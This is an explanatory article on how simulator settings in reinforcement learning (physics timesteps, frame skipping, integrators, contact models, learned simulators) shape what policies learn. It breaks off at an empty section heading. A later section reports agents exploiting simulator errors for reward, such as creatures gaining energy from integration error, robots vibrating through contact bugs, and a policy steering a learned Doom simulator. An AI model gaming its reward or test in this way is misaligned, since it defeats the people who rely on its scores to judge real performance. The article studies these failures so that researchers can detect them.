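# Simulator mismatch in reinforcement learning: how physics constants, timesteps and frame skipping change what a policy learns

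## What is a policy trained on, and which simulator settings can differ?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act by trial and error. The program tries an action, receives a number that rates the outcome, and shifts its behaviour toward actions that earned higher numbers. For robots, this mostly happens inside a simulator, software that computes how a world changes from one moment to the next, because learning takes so many trials. In *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion*, Bao, Peng and Zhou (2025) estimate that learning a stable two-legged walk takes tens of millions of interactions, or months of non-stop running on a physical machine.

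Simulator mismatch is any difference between the simulator where a policy is trained and the environment where it later runs. The policy may later run in another simulator, in a newer build of a game or on a real robot.

### Basic vocabulary

The learner is the *agent*, and whatever it acts on is the *environment*. In CartPole, a small standard example, the agent pushes a cart left or right along a frictionless track to balance a pole hinged to the cart. The environment is always in some *state*, which *Part 1* of OpenAI's reinforcement learning course defines as a complete description of the world. The agent receives an *observation*, which may omit parts of the state, and chooses an *action*. It then receives a *reward*, a number that rates how well it is doing.

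According to the Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole* page, part of the manual for a widely used library of test environments, a policy in CartPole observes four numbers and chooses between two actions. The numbers are the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The reward is 1 per step until the pole tips past 12 degrees, the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, or 500 steps have passed.

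One such attempt is an *episode*, and the rewards collected in it add up to the *return*. Algorithms usually shrink later rewards:

    return = r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + γ³·r₃ + …

Here γ is the *discount factor*, a number below one. As a rule of thumb, rewards more than 1/(1 − γ) decisions away hardly count, so with γ = 0.99 the agent looks about 100 decisions ahead. The length of that horizon in seconds depends on how often the agent decides.

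A *policy* is the rule that maps an observation to an action. It is usually a neural network, whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called *weights*. Training adjusts the weights to increase the expected return. Most algorithms also learn a *value function*, which estimates the expected return from a given state, or from a given action in that state, if the agent follows the policy from then on.

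The last piece is the *transition rule*, which takes the current state and action and gives the next state, or the probability of each possible next state. The standard formalism, the Markov decision process, writes this rule as a single symbol alongside the states, actions, rewards and starting conditions. The simulator computes the rule, so that one symbol covers gravity, friction, motor strength and the length of each time step. The full set of these settings is the *simulator configuration*.

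### Four timing settings

Several different quantities go by the name "timestep", and a good deal of confusion comes from that. A control loop shows them apart:

```
dt    = 0.005   # physics step, in seconds of simulated time
skip  = 4       # frame skip: physics steps per decision
sense = 4       # physics steps between sensor readings
delay = 0       # physics steps from decision to effect

n = 0
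while the episode lasts:
    if n is a multiple of sense:
        observation = read_sensors(state)
    if n is a multiple of skip:
        schedule(policy(observation), for step n + delay)
    if an action is due at step n:
        current_action = that action
    state = advance(state, current_action, dt)
    n = n + 1
```

The *physics step*, `dt`, is the simulated time that one update covers. Smaller steps generally track the true motion more closely but require more computation. The *frame skip*, which roboticists call decimation, is the number of updates per decision. The *decision interval* is the product of the two, here 0.005 × 4 = 0.02 seconds, or 50 decisions a second. The *observation rate* is how often new sensor data arrive. *Latency* is the time from an observation to when the action chosen from it takes effect, so it is the delay in the loop plus how old the reading already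 was.

Halving `dt` alone in this loop also doubles the number of decisions per second. Raising the frame skip from 4 to 8 at the same time keeps the decision rate fixed, so only the physics step changes.

In *Agentic Robot Creation Through Generation, Verification, and Revision*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) trained policies for four robots, including a small 3D-printed gorilla that an AI model had designed. Three of the robots used a physics step of 0.005 seconds and a frame skip of 4, while the gorilla used 0.002 seconds and 10. The physics steps differ, but both combinations give 50 decisions a second. Between decisions, the joints keep the same target positions while the simulator moves the body forward.

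Other projects use different rates. In *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), a humanoid's policy acts about 60 times a second. In *Sim-to-Real Transfer for Muscle-Actuated Robots via Generalized Actuator Networks* (2026), the simulator updates 500 times a second for numerical stability, while the policy acts 100 times a second, a rate that also made learning easier. In Half Cheetah, a two-legged running benchmark, the policy acts less often than in either of these projects.

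| Environment | Physics step | Frame skip | Decision interval | Decisions per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 0.02 s | 1 | 0.02 s | 50 |
| Half Cheetah | 0.01 s | 5 | 0.05 s | 20 |
| Go2, MicroDuck and Ostrich robots | 0.005 s | 4 | 0.02 s | 50 |
| Gorilla robot | 0.002 s | 10 | 0.02 s | 50 |
| Humanoid | 1/120 s | 2 | 1/60 s | 60 |
| Muscle-actuated robot | 0.002 s | 5 | 0.01 s | 100 |

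CartPole and the gorilla have the same number of decisions per second, although their physics steps differ tenfold. All six decision intervals fall within the 0.01 to 0.1 seconds that the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* page recommends. Shorter intervals allow finer movement but require more actions to make progress. The interval can also affect the reward as well as the transition rule. The Farama Foundation's *Half Cheetah* page explains that the environment rewards forward speed, which it calculates by dividing the distance covered by the time between actions.

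Latency is easy to overlook because an ordinary simulator has none. In the experiments of *Homeward* (2026), as in most simulation, physics advances only after the policy has returned its action. A real robot keeps moving while the network computes, and its motors also respond late. *Learning and Control in Physically Coupled Dynamical Systems* (2026) defines action delay as the time between issuing a motor command and the start of the motor's response. A simulator has such delays only if someone adds them. The training set-up of *Chronos Policy* (2026) gives each sensor stream its own rate, from 12.5 to 33.3 readings a second, and its own delivery delay of up to 50 milliseconds. It also starts half of the action sequences up to 100 milliseconds late.

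### The other settings

The most obvious settings that can differ are physics constants, including gravity, the mass of each body part and how that mass is distributed, friction, joint damping and motor strength. Li and colleagues set the friction coefficient between robot and ground to 1.0 and the bounciness of contacts to zero, and by default kept both fixed throughout training.

Simulators also differ in how they handle contact. When a foot meets the floor, the software has to find forces that stop the two from passing through each other. It does this by repeated approximation, and the number of iterations is a setting. MuJoCo's *XML Reference*, the manual for a physics engine common in this research, lists the solver and its iteration count among the global options, along with the timestep, gravity, wind, the integrator and the shape of the friction model. Rapier's *Integration parameters*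 page describes similar controls in an engine for games, including whether each step reuses the previous step's forces as a first guess. The type of contact model also varies between engines. Bao and colleagues contrast rigid models, which capture the abrupt change from sticking to slipping but take a lot of computation, with compliant models, which put a spring and damper between the surfaces and can exaggerate impacts or absorb energy if badly tuned.

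Many simulators assume that a motor delivers exactly the turning force the policy commands. A real motor has a maximum force, and its electrical circuit smooths and delays the command. Bao and colleagues count this mismatch among the main reasons policies that look stable in simulation fail on hardware.

Collision shapes can also differ between simulators, though the difference is less noticeable. MuJoCo accepts only convex collision meshes, so the simulator Newton replaces any other mesh with its convex hull when it passes a model to MuJoCo. This changes the collision boundary, as Newton's *MuJoCo Integration* page warns, so the hollow of a cup, for example, would be filled in.

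None of these settings is fully independent of the rest. *Effective Parameters, Real Behavior* (2026) shows mathematically that the inertia at which a simulated joint best reproduces the real robot depends on the simulation frequency and may not equal the measured inertia. Copying a "correct" constant from one simulator to another can therefore be a mistake.

### CartPole's configuration, line by line

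CartPole is a useful example because it has few settings. Facebook's *Source code for mtenv.envs.control.cartpole* sets gravity to 9.8, the cart's mass to 1.0, the pole's mass to 0.1, half the pole's length to 0.5, the pushing force to 10 and the timestep to 0.02 seconds. These values come from earlier code. The file credits a C program by Rich Sutton, and C code at Colorado State University has the same masses, length, gravity and timestep.

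On every step the program computes the pole's angular acceleration α from the push F, the pole's angle θ and its angular velocity ω:

    T = (F + m·l·ω²·sin θ) / M
    α = (g·sin θ − T·cos θ) / (l·(4/3 − m·cos²θ / M))

M is the combined mass, m the pole's mass and l its half-length. A similar line gives the cart's acceleration. The file includes two integrators for turning accelerations into new positions. The default, Euler's method, moves the pole using its old velocity and then updates the velocity. The alternative, semi-implicit Euler, updates the velocity first.

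Suppose the cart and pole are at rest, with the pole leaning 0.05 radians (about three degrees) to the right, and the agent pushes right. The formula gives an angular acceleration of −13.8 radians per second squared, so the angular velocity after one step is −0.28 radians per second. The default integrator updates the angle using the old velocity, which was zero, so the pole stays at 0.050 radians. The alternative integrator moves it to 0.044 radians, even though the constants and the action are the same.

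In CartPole, the agent makes one decision per physics update, so a single setting of 0.02 seconds is both the physics step and the decision interval. Changing it to 0.01 makes the simulation finer and also makes the agent act twice as often, so an experimenter cannot tell from the score which change mattered. The score also means something different, because 500 steps are now five seconds of balancing instead of ten.

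### Retraining and transfer

The effect of a simulator setting can be defined in two ways, and reports of "sensitivity to the simulator" do not always specify which is meant. Let J(π, c) be the expected return of policy π in configuration c, and let π_c be a policy trained in c. Suppose the configuration changes from c to d.

*Retraining* means training a new policy from scratch in the changed simulator and comparing J(π_d, d) with J(π_c, c). This shows whether the changed world is harder to learn or harder to do well in. *Zero-shot transfer* means running the finished policy in the changed simulator without modifying it, and comparing J(π_c, d) with J(π_c, c).

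Changing a simulator setting can affect a retrained policy very differently from one carried over from the original simulator. Facebook's version of CartPole lets the experimenter vary the push between +10 and −10, and at −10 the "right" action moves the cart left. Retraining with that setting is no harder, since the task is the same with the labels swapped. A policy carried over from the ordinary version drives the cart away from under the falling pole and fails within a fraction of a second.

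A poor transfer score is also ambiguous on its own. A policy might fail under heavier gravity because it doesn't suit the new setting, or because no policy could balance the pole well there. Comparing J(π_c, d) with J(π_d, d) separates these explanations, because both policies are tested under the same settings.

*Homeward* tests pure transfer. Its fixed robot policies lost between 15 and 48 percentage points of success when they had to act on observations a quarter of a second old. They had not been trained with such a delay, so the result doesn't show how well a policy could do if it had been. In *Simulation speed Orbit RL Environment*, a post on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user describes training a four-legged robot at a frame skip of 1 and running the same policy at several other values. The user expected the gait to change, but was surprised that at small values the robot seemed to jump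 in slow motion, as if gravity were weak. The viewer probably drew one image per decision. If so, less simulated time passed between images at small values, and gravity was unchanged.

*Contact-UAN* (2026) combines the two designs. It has three target simulators for a humanoid, each with more joint damping, more joint friction, a longer action delay (one, two or three steps) and a larger sensor error than the last. It trains policies either in the standard simulator or in one with a learned correction for the motors, and uses the targets to measure the mismatch. This is a good way to compare training simulators, but it cannot show which setting harms performance, because all four increase together.

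When a policy is meant for a physical robot, transfer is usually the only possible experiment. Li and colleagues ran their walking and hand-waving policies directly on the printed gorilla robot. They also retrained from scratch many times, but they changed the reward and the reference motion, not the simulator.

### How the settings end up in the weights

The gorilla's basic observation contains a velocity command, the position and speed of each joint, the previous action, and the direction of gravity relative to the body, which shows how far the body is tilted. The gorilla has eight joints, so the observation has 30 numbers. It doesn't include any masses, the friction coefficient, the physics step or the decision interval.

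Those quantities affect the policy only through their consequences. The policy acts, the simulator computes the next state with friction at 1.0 and a decision every 0.02 seconds, and the algorithm adjusts the weights toward actions that led to higher returns. One training run in this set-up can contain 295 million such transitions, about 68 days of simulated time. The policy learns a rule like "at this tilt and this speed, move the leg this far", where the distance is right for that body, that floor and that interval. *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization* (Tallec, Blier and Ollivier, 2019) makes the same point formally for timing. It starts from one continuous world and defines a separate decision problem for every decision interval. Each problem has its own transition rule, and each action stays constant until the next decision. A policy that solves one of these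 problems has no input that tells it which one it is in.

The remedy is to supply the settings as inputs. Facebook's CartPole can give the agent five extra numbers that encode gravity, the two masses, the pole's length and the force of the push. For real robots, Bao and colleagues describe policies that receive running estimates of properties such as mass and friction, and others with a memory of recent observations and actions, from which a network can infer the same properties indirectly. These methods are used with domain randomization, which draws new settings during training, because a network trained only with gravity at 9.8 can't learn how to respond to a different value. Someone also has to choose which settings to include. The five numbers in Facebook's CartPole cover every physics constant in the file but leave out the 0.02-second timestep.

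## How does the physics step change the simulated world?

The laws of motion give a body's acceleration at a single instant. A simulator uses a rule called an *integrator* to turn that acceleration into movement over a whole physics step, during which the velocity and usually the acceleration keep changing. Simple integrators treat a changing quantity as constant during the step, so the simulated path differs from the true one, and longer steps generally increase this error. Training fits the policy to the simulated path, including its error.

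### Two versions of Euler's method

One moving body is enough to show most of the effects. Let x be its position, v its velocity and h the physics step. Two common integrators differ only in the order of two lines:

```
# explicit Euler
a = acceleration(x)
x = x + h * v        # old velocity
v = v + h * a

# semi-implicit Euler
a = acceleration(x)
v = v + h * a
x = x + h * v        # new velocity
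```

The CartPole file offers two integrators, explicit Euler (the default) and semi-implicit Euler. Explicit Euler moves the body at its old velocity for the whole step, while semi-implicit Euler uses the new velocity. Under constant gravity, the correct position is exactly halfway between their results, because the average velocity over the step is the mean of the old and new velocities.

Robotics engines tend to use the semi-implicit version. *DeepMind Control Suite* (Tassa, Doron and colleagues, 2018), which describes a set of simulated control tasks for comparing learning algorithms, reports that this version is MuJoCo's default and that most of the tasks keep it. DART, another robotics engine, follows the same order but also handles contacts. According to the *Numerical Methods Primer* in its manual, DART computes accelerations, updates the velocities, corrects them so that bodies respect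 contacts and joints, and then updates the positions.

### A jump that only one build allows

Suppose a game character leaves the ground at 5 m/s under gravity of 10 m/s². In continuous time the jump peaks at v²/(2g), which is 1.25 m. Now run it with semi-implicit Euler at 20 steps a second. Each step lasts 0.05 s, so gravity takes 0.5 m/s off the velocity before the character moves at all. The first step runs at 4.5 m/s, the next at 4.0, and so on:

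    peak = 0.05 × (4.5 + 4.0 + 3.5 + … + 0.5) = 1.125 m

At 60 steps a second the sum has more terms, each smaller, and comes to about 1.208 m. When a step ends exactly at the top of the jump, as it does here, the general formulas are

    semi-implicit Euler:  peak = v²/(2g) − v·h/2
    explicit Euler:       peak = v²/(2g) + v·h/2

| Steps per second | Peak, semi-implicit | Peak, explicit |
|---|---|---|
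| 20 | 1.125 m | 1.375 m |
| 60 | 1.208 m | 1.292 m |
| 200 | 1.238 m | 1.263 m |

With semi-implicit Euler, the character can reach a 1.2 m ledge when the physics runs at 60 steps a second, but not at 20. A policy trained at 60 steps that relies on the ledge will jump at the wall over and over at 20. Retraining can't teach it to reach the ledge, because no policy can make that jump at 20 steps. A policy trained at 20 steps doesn't visibly fail at 60, but it keeps taking the longer route it learned even though a shortcut now exists.

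The timestep also changes jump length. The true flight lasts one second, but the semi-implicit character lands one step early, after 0.983 s at 60 steps a second and 0.95 s at 20. At a running speed of 4 m/s, it travels 3.93 m at 60 steps a second and 3.80 m at 20, so, as with the ledge, it can clear a 3.9 m gap only at the higher rate.

Under constant gravity, moving the body at the mean of its old and new velocities eliminates the integration error. This fix is not exact for springs, pendulums and contacts, because their accelerations depend on position.

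### Why gravity and the step are partly interchangeable

Subtracting one semi-implicit update from the next removes the velocity from the jump altogether:

    x(n+1) − 2·x(n) + x(n−1) = −g·h²

Gravity and the timestep now appear only as the product g·h². The launch speed v enters through a second product, v·h, which is the distance the character would cover in the first step without gravity. Any two simulations with the same values of these two products produce the same sequence of heights.

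At 20 steps a second, the jump has a g·h² of 0.025 m and a v·h of 0.25 m. A simulator running at 60 steps a second reproduces it exactly if gravity is 90 m/s² and the launch speed is 15 m/s. The character passes through the same heights and peaks at the same 1.125 m, but in a third of the time. A policy that receives only positions and acts once per step couldn't distinguish the two worlds. One that also receives velocities could, because the launch speed would be 15 m/s instead of 5 m/s.

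Pushes and sliding friction are also accelerations, so they enter through h². Other quantities scale differently, so the constants and the step are only partly interchangeable. Air drag proportional to speed enters through h alone. A motor delay of 50 milliseconds lasts three steps at 60 steps per second but one step at 20, and a reward for speed triples when everything moves three times as fast.

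In an environment like CartPole, the agent makes one decision per physics step, so changing the timestep also changes how much gravity and the agent's push affect motion within one decision. Reducing the timestep from 0.02 to 0.01 s cuts the displacement each causes per decision to a quarter. Experiments that vary the timestep therefore partly measure the same effect as experiments that vary gravity.

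### Energy drift

A jump is over in a second. In motion that repeats, small errors can pile up. A pendulum one metre long, swinging gently, behaves like a weight on a spring, with acceleration −ω²x and ω² = 9.8. Without friction its energy, which is proportional to v² + ω²x², should never change. One step of explicit Euler gives

    x' = x + h·v
    v' = v − h·ω²·x

    v'² + ω²·x'² = (1 + ω²·h²) · (v² + ω²·x²)

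The terms in x·v cancel on squaring, leaving the factor 1 + ω²h². Each step multiplies the energy by this factor, regardless of the pendulum's state. With h = 0.02, the factor is 1.00392, and at 50 steps a second the energy grows by about 22% a second, or sevenfold in ten seconds. With h = 0.005, it grows by 5% a second. A policy that has to swing this pendulum up gets some of the energy it needs from the simulation error, while a policy that has to bring it to rest must brake harder than a real pendulum would require.

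Swapping the two lines gives semi-implicit Euler, which almost eliminates this problem. It exactly conserves v² + ω²x² − hω²·x·v rather than the true energy. Because the extra term stays small, the true energy oscillates by about 3% either way at h = 0.02 but never drifts away. The documentation of featherstone, a physics library, describes the two methods the same way and recommends explicit Euler only for comparison and debugging.

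### The stability limit and stiff contacts

Semi-implicit Euler has a limit of its own. For the same oscillator, removing the velocity as before gives

    x(n+1) = (2 − ω²·h²)·x(n) − x(n−1)

Suppose each step multiplies the position by some number λ. Then λ² − (2 − ω²h²)·λ + 1 = 0, and the two solutions of this equation always have a product of 1. As long as ω²h² is below 4, both are complex numbers of size 1, and the motion oscillates without growing. Above 4 they are real and unequal, so one of them is larger than 1 in size, and the oscillation grows at every step. The boundary is

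    h = 2/ω

For the pendulum this limit is 0.64 seconds, longer than any step people would choose. Contact can make the limit much shorter. One simple way to keep a foot out of the floor is a very stiff spring that pushes back in proportion to the overlap. With a stiffness k of 100,000 N/m and a mass m of 1 kg, ω is √(k/m), or 316 radians a second, and the limit is about 6.3 milliseconds. With a 10-millisecond step, the solution larger in magnitude is −7.9, so if the spring could also pull, the body would cross the surface at every step and end up nearly eight times as far from it as before. The limit is lower for lighter parts, falling to 2 milliseconds for a 0.1 kg foot on the same floor.

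A longer physics step therefore requires a softer floor. For a body of mass m and a step of h, the floor's stiffness has to stay below 4m/h². For a 1 kg body, that limit is 160,000 N/m at a 5-millisecond step and 10,000 N/m at 20 milliseconds. At rest, the body sinks about 1 millimetre into a floor with a stiffness of 10,000 N/m and about 0.1 millimetres at 100,000 N/m.

Even a step under the limit can add energy, because a floor pushes but never pulls. If the 1 kg body starts at rest 1 mm inside the 100,000 N/m floor, with a 5 ms step and no gravity, the floor pushes it with a force of 100 N. After one step, the body is moving at 0.5 m/s and is 1.5 mm above the surface. It has 0.125 joules of kinetic energy, but the spring had stored only 0.05. An ordinary spring would now pull the body back and recover the surplus, but the floor exerts no force on a body above it, so the body keeps the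 extra energy.

### How contact solvers tie friction and penetration to the step

Physics engines use more refined contact models than a bare spring, but the physics step still limits how stiff a contact can be. *Rigid constraint model*, from the manual of Genesis, a simulator that follows MuJoCo's conventions, describes contact as a damped spring that should remove an overlap within roughly a set time constant. A shorter constant makes the contact stiffer. MuJoCo's default is 0.02 seconds, according to Newton. For stability, the constant should be at least twice the physics step, so the default suits steps of up to 0.01 seconds. A step of 0.02 seconds requires raising the constant to 0.04, which makes the contact about four times as soft because stiffness falls with the square of the time constant.

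Engines such as DART handle contact with impulses, which are sudden changes of velocity. In each step, the friction impulse can be at most the friction coefficient μ times the impulse that holds the body up. For a body resting on the floor, this limits the loss of speed to μ·g·h per step, where g is gravity and h is the timestep. A box sliding at 1 m/s with μ = 0.5 and gravity of 10 m/s² should stop after 10 cm. With a 0.02-second step, the box loses 0.1 m/s before each move and stops after 9 cm. With a 0.005-second step, it stops after 9.75 cm. The larger timestep therefore makes the box behave as if the floor were rougher, even though the friction coefficient is the same.

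Penetration depends even more directly on the step, because a basic collision check tests for overlap only once per step. A foot coming down at 5 m/s travels 10 cm in a 0.02-second step, so it can sink almost that far into the floor, or pass right through a thin wall, before the engine detects the collision. With a 0.005-second step, the limit is 2.5 cm. Many game engines then remove a fixed fraction of the overlap at each step. If that fraction is a fifth, half of the overlap is gone after about three steps, or 0.05 seconds at 60 steps a second and 0.016 seconds at 200. The solver also runs a set number of iterations per step, so halving the step doubles the iterations in each simulated second.

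In a robot simulator, the controllers that pull joints toward target positions can act like stiff springs, as contacts do. According to DART, large timesteps can destabilise high-gain controllers, as well as stiff springs and damping.

### Better integrators: the Acrobot audit

A more accurate integrator allows a longer step. The usual choice is the fourth-order Runge–Kutta method (RK4), which computes the rate of change four times per step: once at the start, twice at estimates of the midpoint and once at an estimate of the end. It then steps forward using a weighted average of these rates, with the midpoint rates counted double. *MPC and RL*, a lecture course by Boedecker and Diehl, compares RK4 with Euler's method on a quantity that starts at 1 and grows at a rate equal to its current value. After one unit of time, the exact value is 2.718. Four Euler steps give 2.441, while one RK4 step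 gives 2.708 with the same number of rate calculations.

Because RK4 is accurate, designers may be tempted to use very long steps. Acrobot is a standard benchmark in which the agent swings up a double pendulum with a motor only at the middle joint. The Gymnasium library simulates it using RK4 with a step of 0.2 seconds, ten times as long as CartPole's. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael (2026), in *Diagnosing Faults in Reinforcement Learning Simulators with Canonical Polynomial Invariants*, measured how far the energy drifts when it should stay constant. They then introduced errors into the simulator and tested how small an error they could trace by checking energy conservation.

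| Physics step | Relative energy drift | Smallest traceable error in a mass or length |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 s (as shipped) | 0.00355 | none, up to 30% |
| 0.05 s | 0.00000419 | 0.1% or less |
| 0.01 s | 0.0000000152 | 0.1% or less |

Cutting the step to a quarter reduced the drift by a factor of about 850. With explicit Euler, the same cut only reduced the pendulum's growth from 22% to 5%. At the default step, integration error violates energy conservation more than making the second link 30% too heavy does. A physical constant in Acrobot can therefore be badly wrong without being detectable from the energy. Comparing trajectories directly would still expose the error, since making the first link's length wrong by 1% changed them by 1.6 radians a second.

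The energy drift need not be a problem for a policy trained and tested with a 0.2-second step. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael say that it alters no reported score, and they also compared 350 pairs of simulator releases and found no changed dynamics. The drift matters when a policy moves to hardware or to a simulator with a smaller step, because the pendulum there keeps its energy and the policy learned its timing on one that doesn't.

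### Implicit steps and soft robots

Another way to lengthen the step is to make the integrator *implicit*. Implicit Euler uses the acceleration at the end of the step instead of the start:

    v' = v + h·a(x')
    x' = x + h·v'

The new position x' now appears on both sides of the equation, so the computer has to solve for it at every step. The method divides an oscillator's energy by 1 + ω²h² at each step, whereas explicit Euler multiplies it by that factor, so the simulation stays stable however stiff the spring is. But motion dies out too soon. The one-metre pendulum loses about 18% of its energy a second at h = 0.02, and the stiff contact spring keeps only an eleventh of its energy after one 10-millisecond step, which removes any bounce. MuJoCo offers an optional integrator with a similar trade-off. It solves the contact problem directly in discrete time and keeps stiff elements stable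 at any timestep, but gives up some advantages of the continuous-time formulation, such as the choice of more sophisticated integrators.

Soft robots benefit most from shorter physics steps. According to ArtiSynth's *Mechanical Models II*, part of the manual for a simulator of deformable bodies, most explicit integration methods become unstable if the step exceeds the time a disturbance takes to cross the body's smallest element. Stiffer material carries disturbances faster, so it needs shorter steps.

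*Rapidly Learning Soft Robot Control via Implicit Time-Stepping* (Choi, Tong and Huang, 2025) compares training in an explicit simulator, Elastica, with training in an implicit one, DisMech. The robot is a flexible arm one metre long, modelled as 20 short segments. With the stiffness and density they used, a stretching wave crosses one segment in about 0.0005 seconds. Elastica used a timestep of 0.0002 seconds, safely below that crossing time, while DisMech used 0.05 seconds, a hundred times the crossing time. In both simulators, the arm received a new command every 0.1 seconds in free space and every 0.5 seconds among obstacles, so one command in free space spanned 500 steps in Elastica and two in DisMech.

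Policies learned almost equally well per decision in both simulators, but DisMech simulated each decision about six times faster in free space and 24 to 40 times faster among obstacles. Policies also transferred fairly well between the simulators when the task involved no contact. In a task of following a moving target, they lost less than a tenth of their return despite a 250-fold difference in physics step. Policies trained in Elastica scored 95 there and 87 in DisMech, and policies trained in DisMech scored 96 there and 90 in Elastica.

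The two simulators differed most clearly when the arm touched obstacles. In one task, the arm, which was 10 cm thick, had to pass through a 12 cm gap. Policies trained in Elastica failed this task completely in DisMech, and on a course with random obstacles they lost over 40% of their return. Choi and colleagues attribute this to Elastica's contact model, a simple spring that begins to resist slightly above the surface and still lets the arm sink in. The scores recovered only after they softened DisMech's contacts to match. Policies trained with DisMech's harder contacts worked in Elastica without such an adjustment. The comparison changed both the integrator and the contact model, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the timestep. However, the results without contact suggest that an implicit integrator can take very long steps before performance on slow, smooth movements declines.

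### When training finds the errors

The errors described so far affect a policy much as a slightly wrong measurement would, but a policy can also learn to exploit them. Training searches through enormous numbers of simulated motions and reinforces whatever earns more reward. If an odd movement earns more reward because it gains energy from integration errors, the algorithm can't distinguish it from good technique.

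Tassa and colleagues repeat a warning they call Sims' Law. Karl Sims, who evolved the bodies and controllers of virtual creatures, wrote in 1994 that energy leaks and even rounding errors "will inevitably be discovered and exploited". Sims used evolutionary search, which copies and mutates the best performers, but reinforcement learning has the same problem because it also keeps what scores well.

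An absurd behaviour with a high score can also come from a coding mistake or a reward for the wrong thing. Shrinking the physics step while holding the decision interval fixed helps show whether the integrator is responsible, because integration errors shrink with the step. A smaller step usually won't fix a coding mistake, and even perfect physics wouldn't fix a badly chosen reward.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes by Joel Lehman and colleagues, includes two cases that clearly involve the physics step. Sims's simulator at first used a simple Euler method, and some swimming creatures sped through the water by twitching small body parts very fast. The oscillator formula suggests why this worked. Explicit Euler's energy gain per step is ω²h², so a twitch ten times as fast has a hundred times the gain. Sims's finished system used a Runge–Kutta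 method that estimates its own error and adapts the step size.

In the other case, the search could change the step by changing the robot's size. Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots made of small cells, in a simulator that saved computing time by giving robots with fewer cells a longer step. The evolved robots shrank to a handful of cells. With the longer step, their lowest cells sank into the ground before the simulator detected a collision, and the corrective force threw them upward, much as in the floor example above. The robots moved across the ground by vibrating. To stop this, the researchers added damping at the ground, set a larger minimum size and changed the formula for the step.

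Ordinary coding faults can produce behavior that looks like the result of a coarse physics step. In a 1997 experiment by Feldt, software evolved to brake aircraft landing on a carrier scored almost perfectly at once because it commanded forces so large that the number overflowed and the program recorded a force of zero. In the video game NERO, evolved robots wiggled up vertical walls because of a fault in the game engine. Sims's jumping creatures knocked two of their own corners together and flew into the air because of an error in the collision code. A finer step would not have corrected the overflow, and it probably would not have corrected the other two faults.

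Sims also met the third kind of trouble. Creatures meant to walk were scored on their average ground speed over ten seconds, and evolution produced tall, rigid towers that fell over. The simulator modelled the fall correctly, and Sims fixed the problem by letting each creature settle before measuring its speed.

Reinforcement learning agents have also exploited simulators in ways that have a mixture of causes, some unrelated to the physics step. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) recounts a hide-and-seek experiment that Baker and colleagues ran in MuJoCo with movable boxes and ramps. The seekers learned to climb onto a box and "surf" it over the hiders' walls. This worked because the modelling let agents push themselves along without footing on the ground, which has nothing to do with the step. The hiders learned to push ramps into a corner at an angle that sent them through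 the wall and out of play. That may well be a contact error of the kind described above, since a simulated wall yields under enough force, though a finer step might not have been enough to prevent it. In an early version, the hiders picked up a wall and ran away with it forever, which was possible because the arena had no boundaries, not because of a physics error.

Tassa and colleagues used learning agents to test the physics of the DeepMind Control Suite, noting that agents are better than people at finding instabilities. They ran several agents on every task and revised the task until the physics was stable and there was nothing to exploit. They admitted a task to the benchmark only if at least one agent solved it properly. Scores alone won't reveal an exploit, because exploits score well. Tassa, Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues (2020), who describe *dm_control*, the software package around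 the suite, recommend watching the agent in an interactive viewer.

Behaviours that exploit simulator errors are also the least likely to work in a different simulator. An ordinary walk only needs the ground to be roughly where the simulator puts it, but the vibrating robots relied on one particular error and can't move with a shorter timestep.

### Learned simulators

Some researchers replace the equations of motion with a neural network that predicts the next state from recent states and actions. This kind of simulator also advances in steps, but it has no underlying equations that shorter steps would approximate more closely, so the check above cannot be used. Each prediction becomes an input to the next, so errors can build up as they do in an integrator.

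Dharna and colleagues describe an early example from 2018, in which Ha and Schmidhuber trained a network to imitate a level of the video game Doom and then trained a small policy inside the network. In some runs, the policy moved in ways that kept the simulated monsters from ever firing and made fireballs that had begun to form go out, which doesn't happen in the real game. The policy could read the network's internal state, which made it easier to steer the network's predictions in its favor.

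*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, November 2026) examined how this problem affects a walking robot. Singh studied a published network that predicts the motion of ANYmal D, a four-legged robot, 50 times a second. Singh rebuilt the network, trained copies on a recording of the robot walking, trained policies inside those copies, and then tested the policies in a conventional MuJoCo model of the robot. The MuJoCo model was a fair test because the walking policy released by the network's original developers fell in only one of 80 episodes there.

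Policies trained in three of the rebuilt simulators fell in every episode, even though they had returns of 5.1, 4.0 and 3.8 inside those simulators. A policy trained in the developers' released network had a lower return inside that network, 2.1, but fell in only 10% of episodes.

Singh traced much of this to the recording, which has 10,000 rows and no falls. Because the rebuilt networks had no falls to learn from, at most 0.2% of their imagined episodes ended in one, while the same policies fell every time in MuJoCo. The failed policies also reached states and commands 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the recorded data than the developers' policy did, compared with 1.9 times for the policy trained in the released network.

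Singh then trained new networks from scratch on more data, six million MuJoCo transitions that included random motion, but these networks also failed. One policy trained on them learned to end each imagined episode after a single step, because the reward included a penalty for the network's uncertainty that exceeded any reward the policy could get by walking. This was a fault in the reward, separate from the faults in the simulator. Singh also found two mistakes in the new networks' training, poorly scaled data and far too few updates, so their failure is weak evidence against learned simulators in general.

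In the more telling experiment, Singh made 18 copies of the released network, which was known to produce walking policies, and trained each a little further on data from the MuJoCo model. All 18 predicted the robot's motion better than the original, both one step and eight steps ahead, but policies trained in 13 of them failed. At the original learning rate, 20 small updates were enough to cause failure. Singh has no settled explanation, but the prediction errors were measured on commands from a robot that was already walking well, and a policy in training spends much of its time in other states. Running the developers' walking policy inside each copy was a better guide to which copies would produce good policies. Two measures from that test ranked the simulators by policy quality with correlations of about 0.8, although they may only reflect how far each copy had moved from the original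 network.

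## Why do learning algorithms depend on how often the agent acts?

When researchers shorten the time between an agent's decisions and retrain it with the same algorithm, they often get a worse policy, and sometimes the agent learns nothing. This happens because the algorithm's settings are measured in decisions, while falling, steering and reaching take a certain number of seconds. Changing the interval therefore changes what those settings amount to in seconds. In principle, acting more often can't make an agent worse. An agent that decides 200 times a second can imitate one that decides 50 times a second by choosing each action four times in a row, and it can also react sooner when something goes wrong.

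Nearly all the experiments below train a new policy for each interval.

### The horizon shrinks

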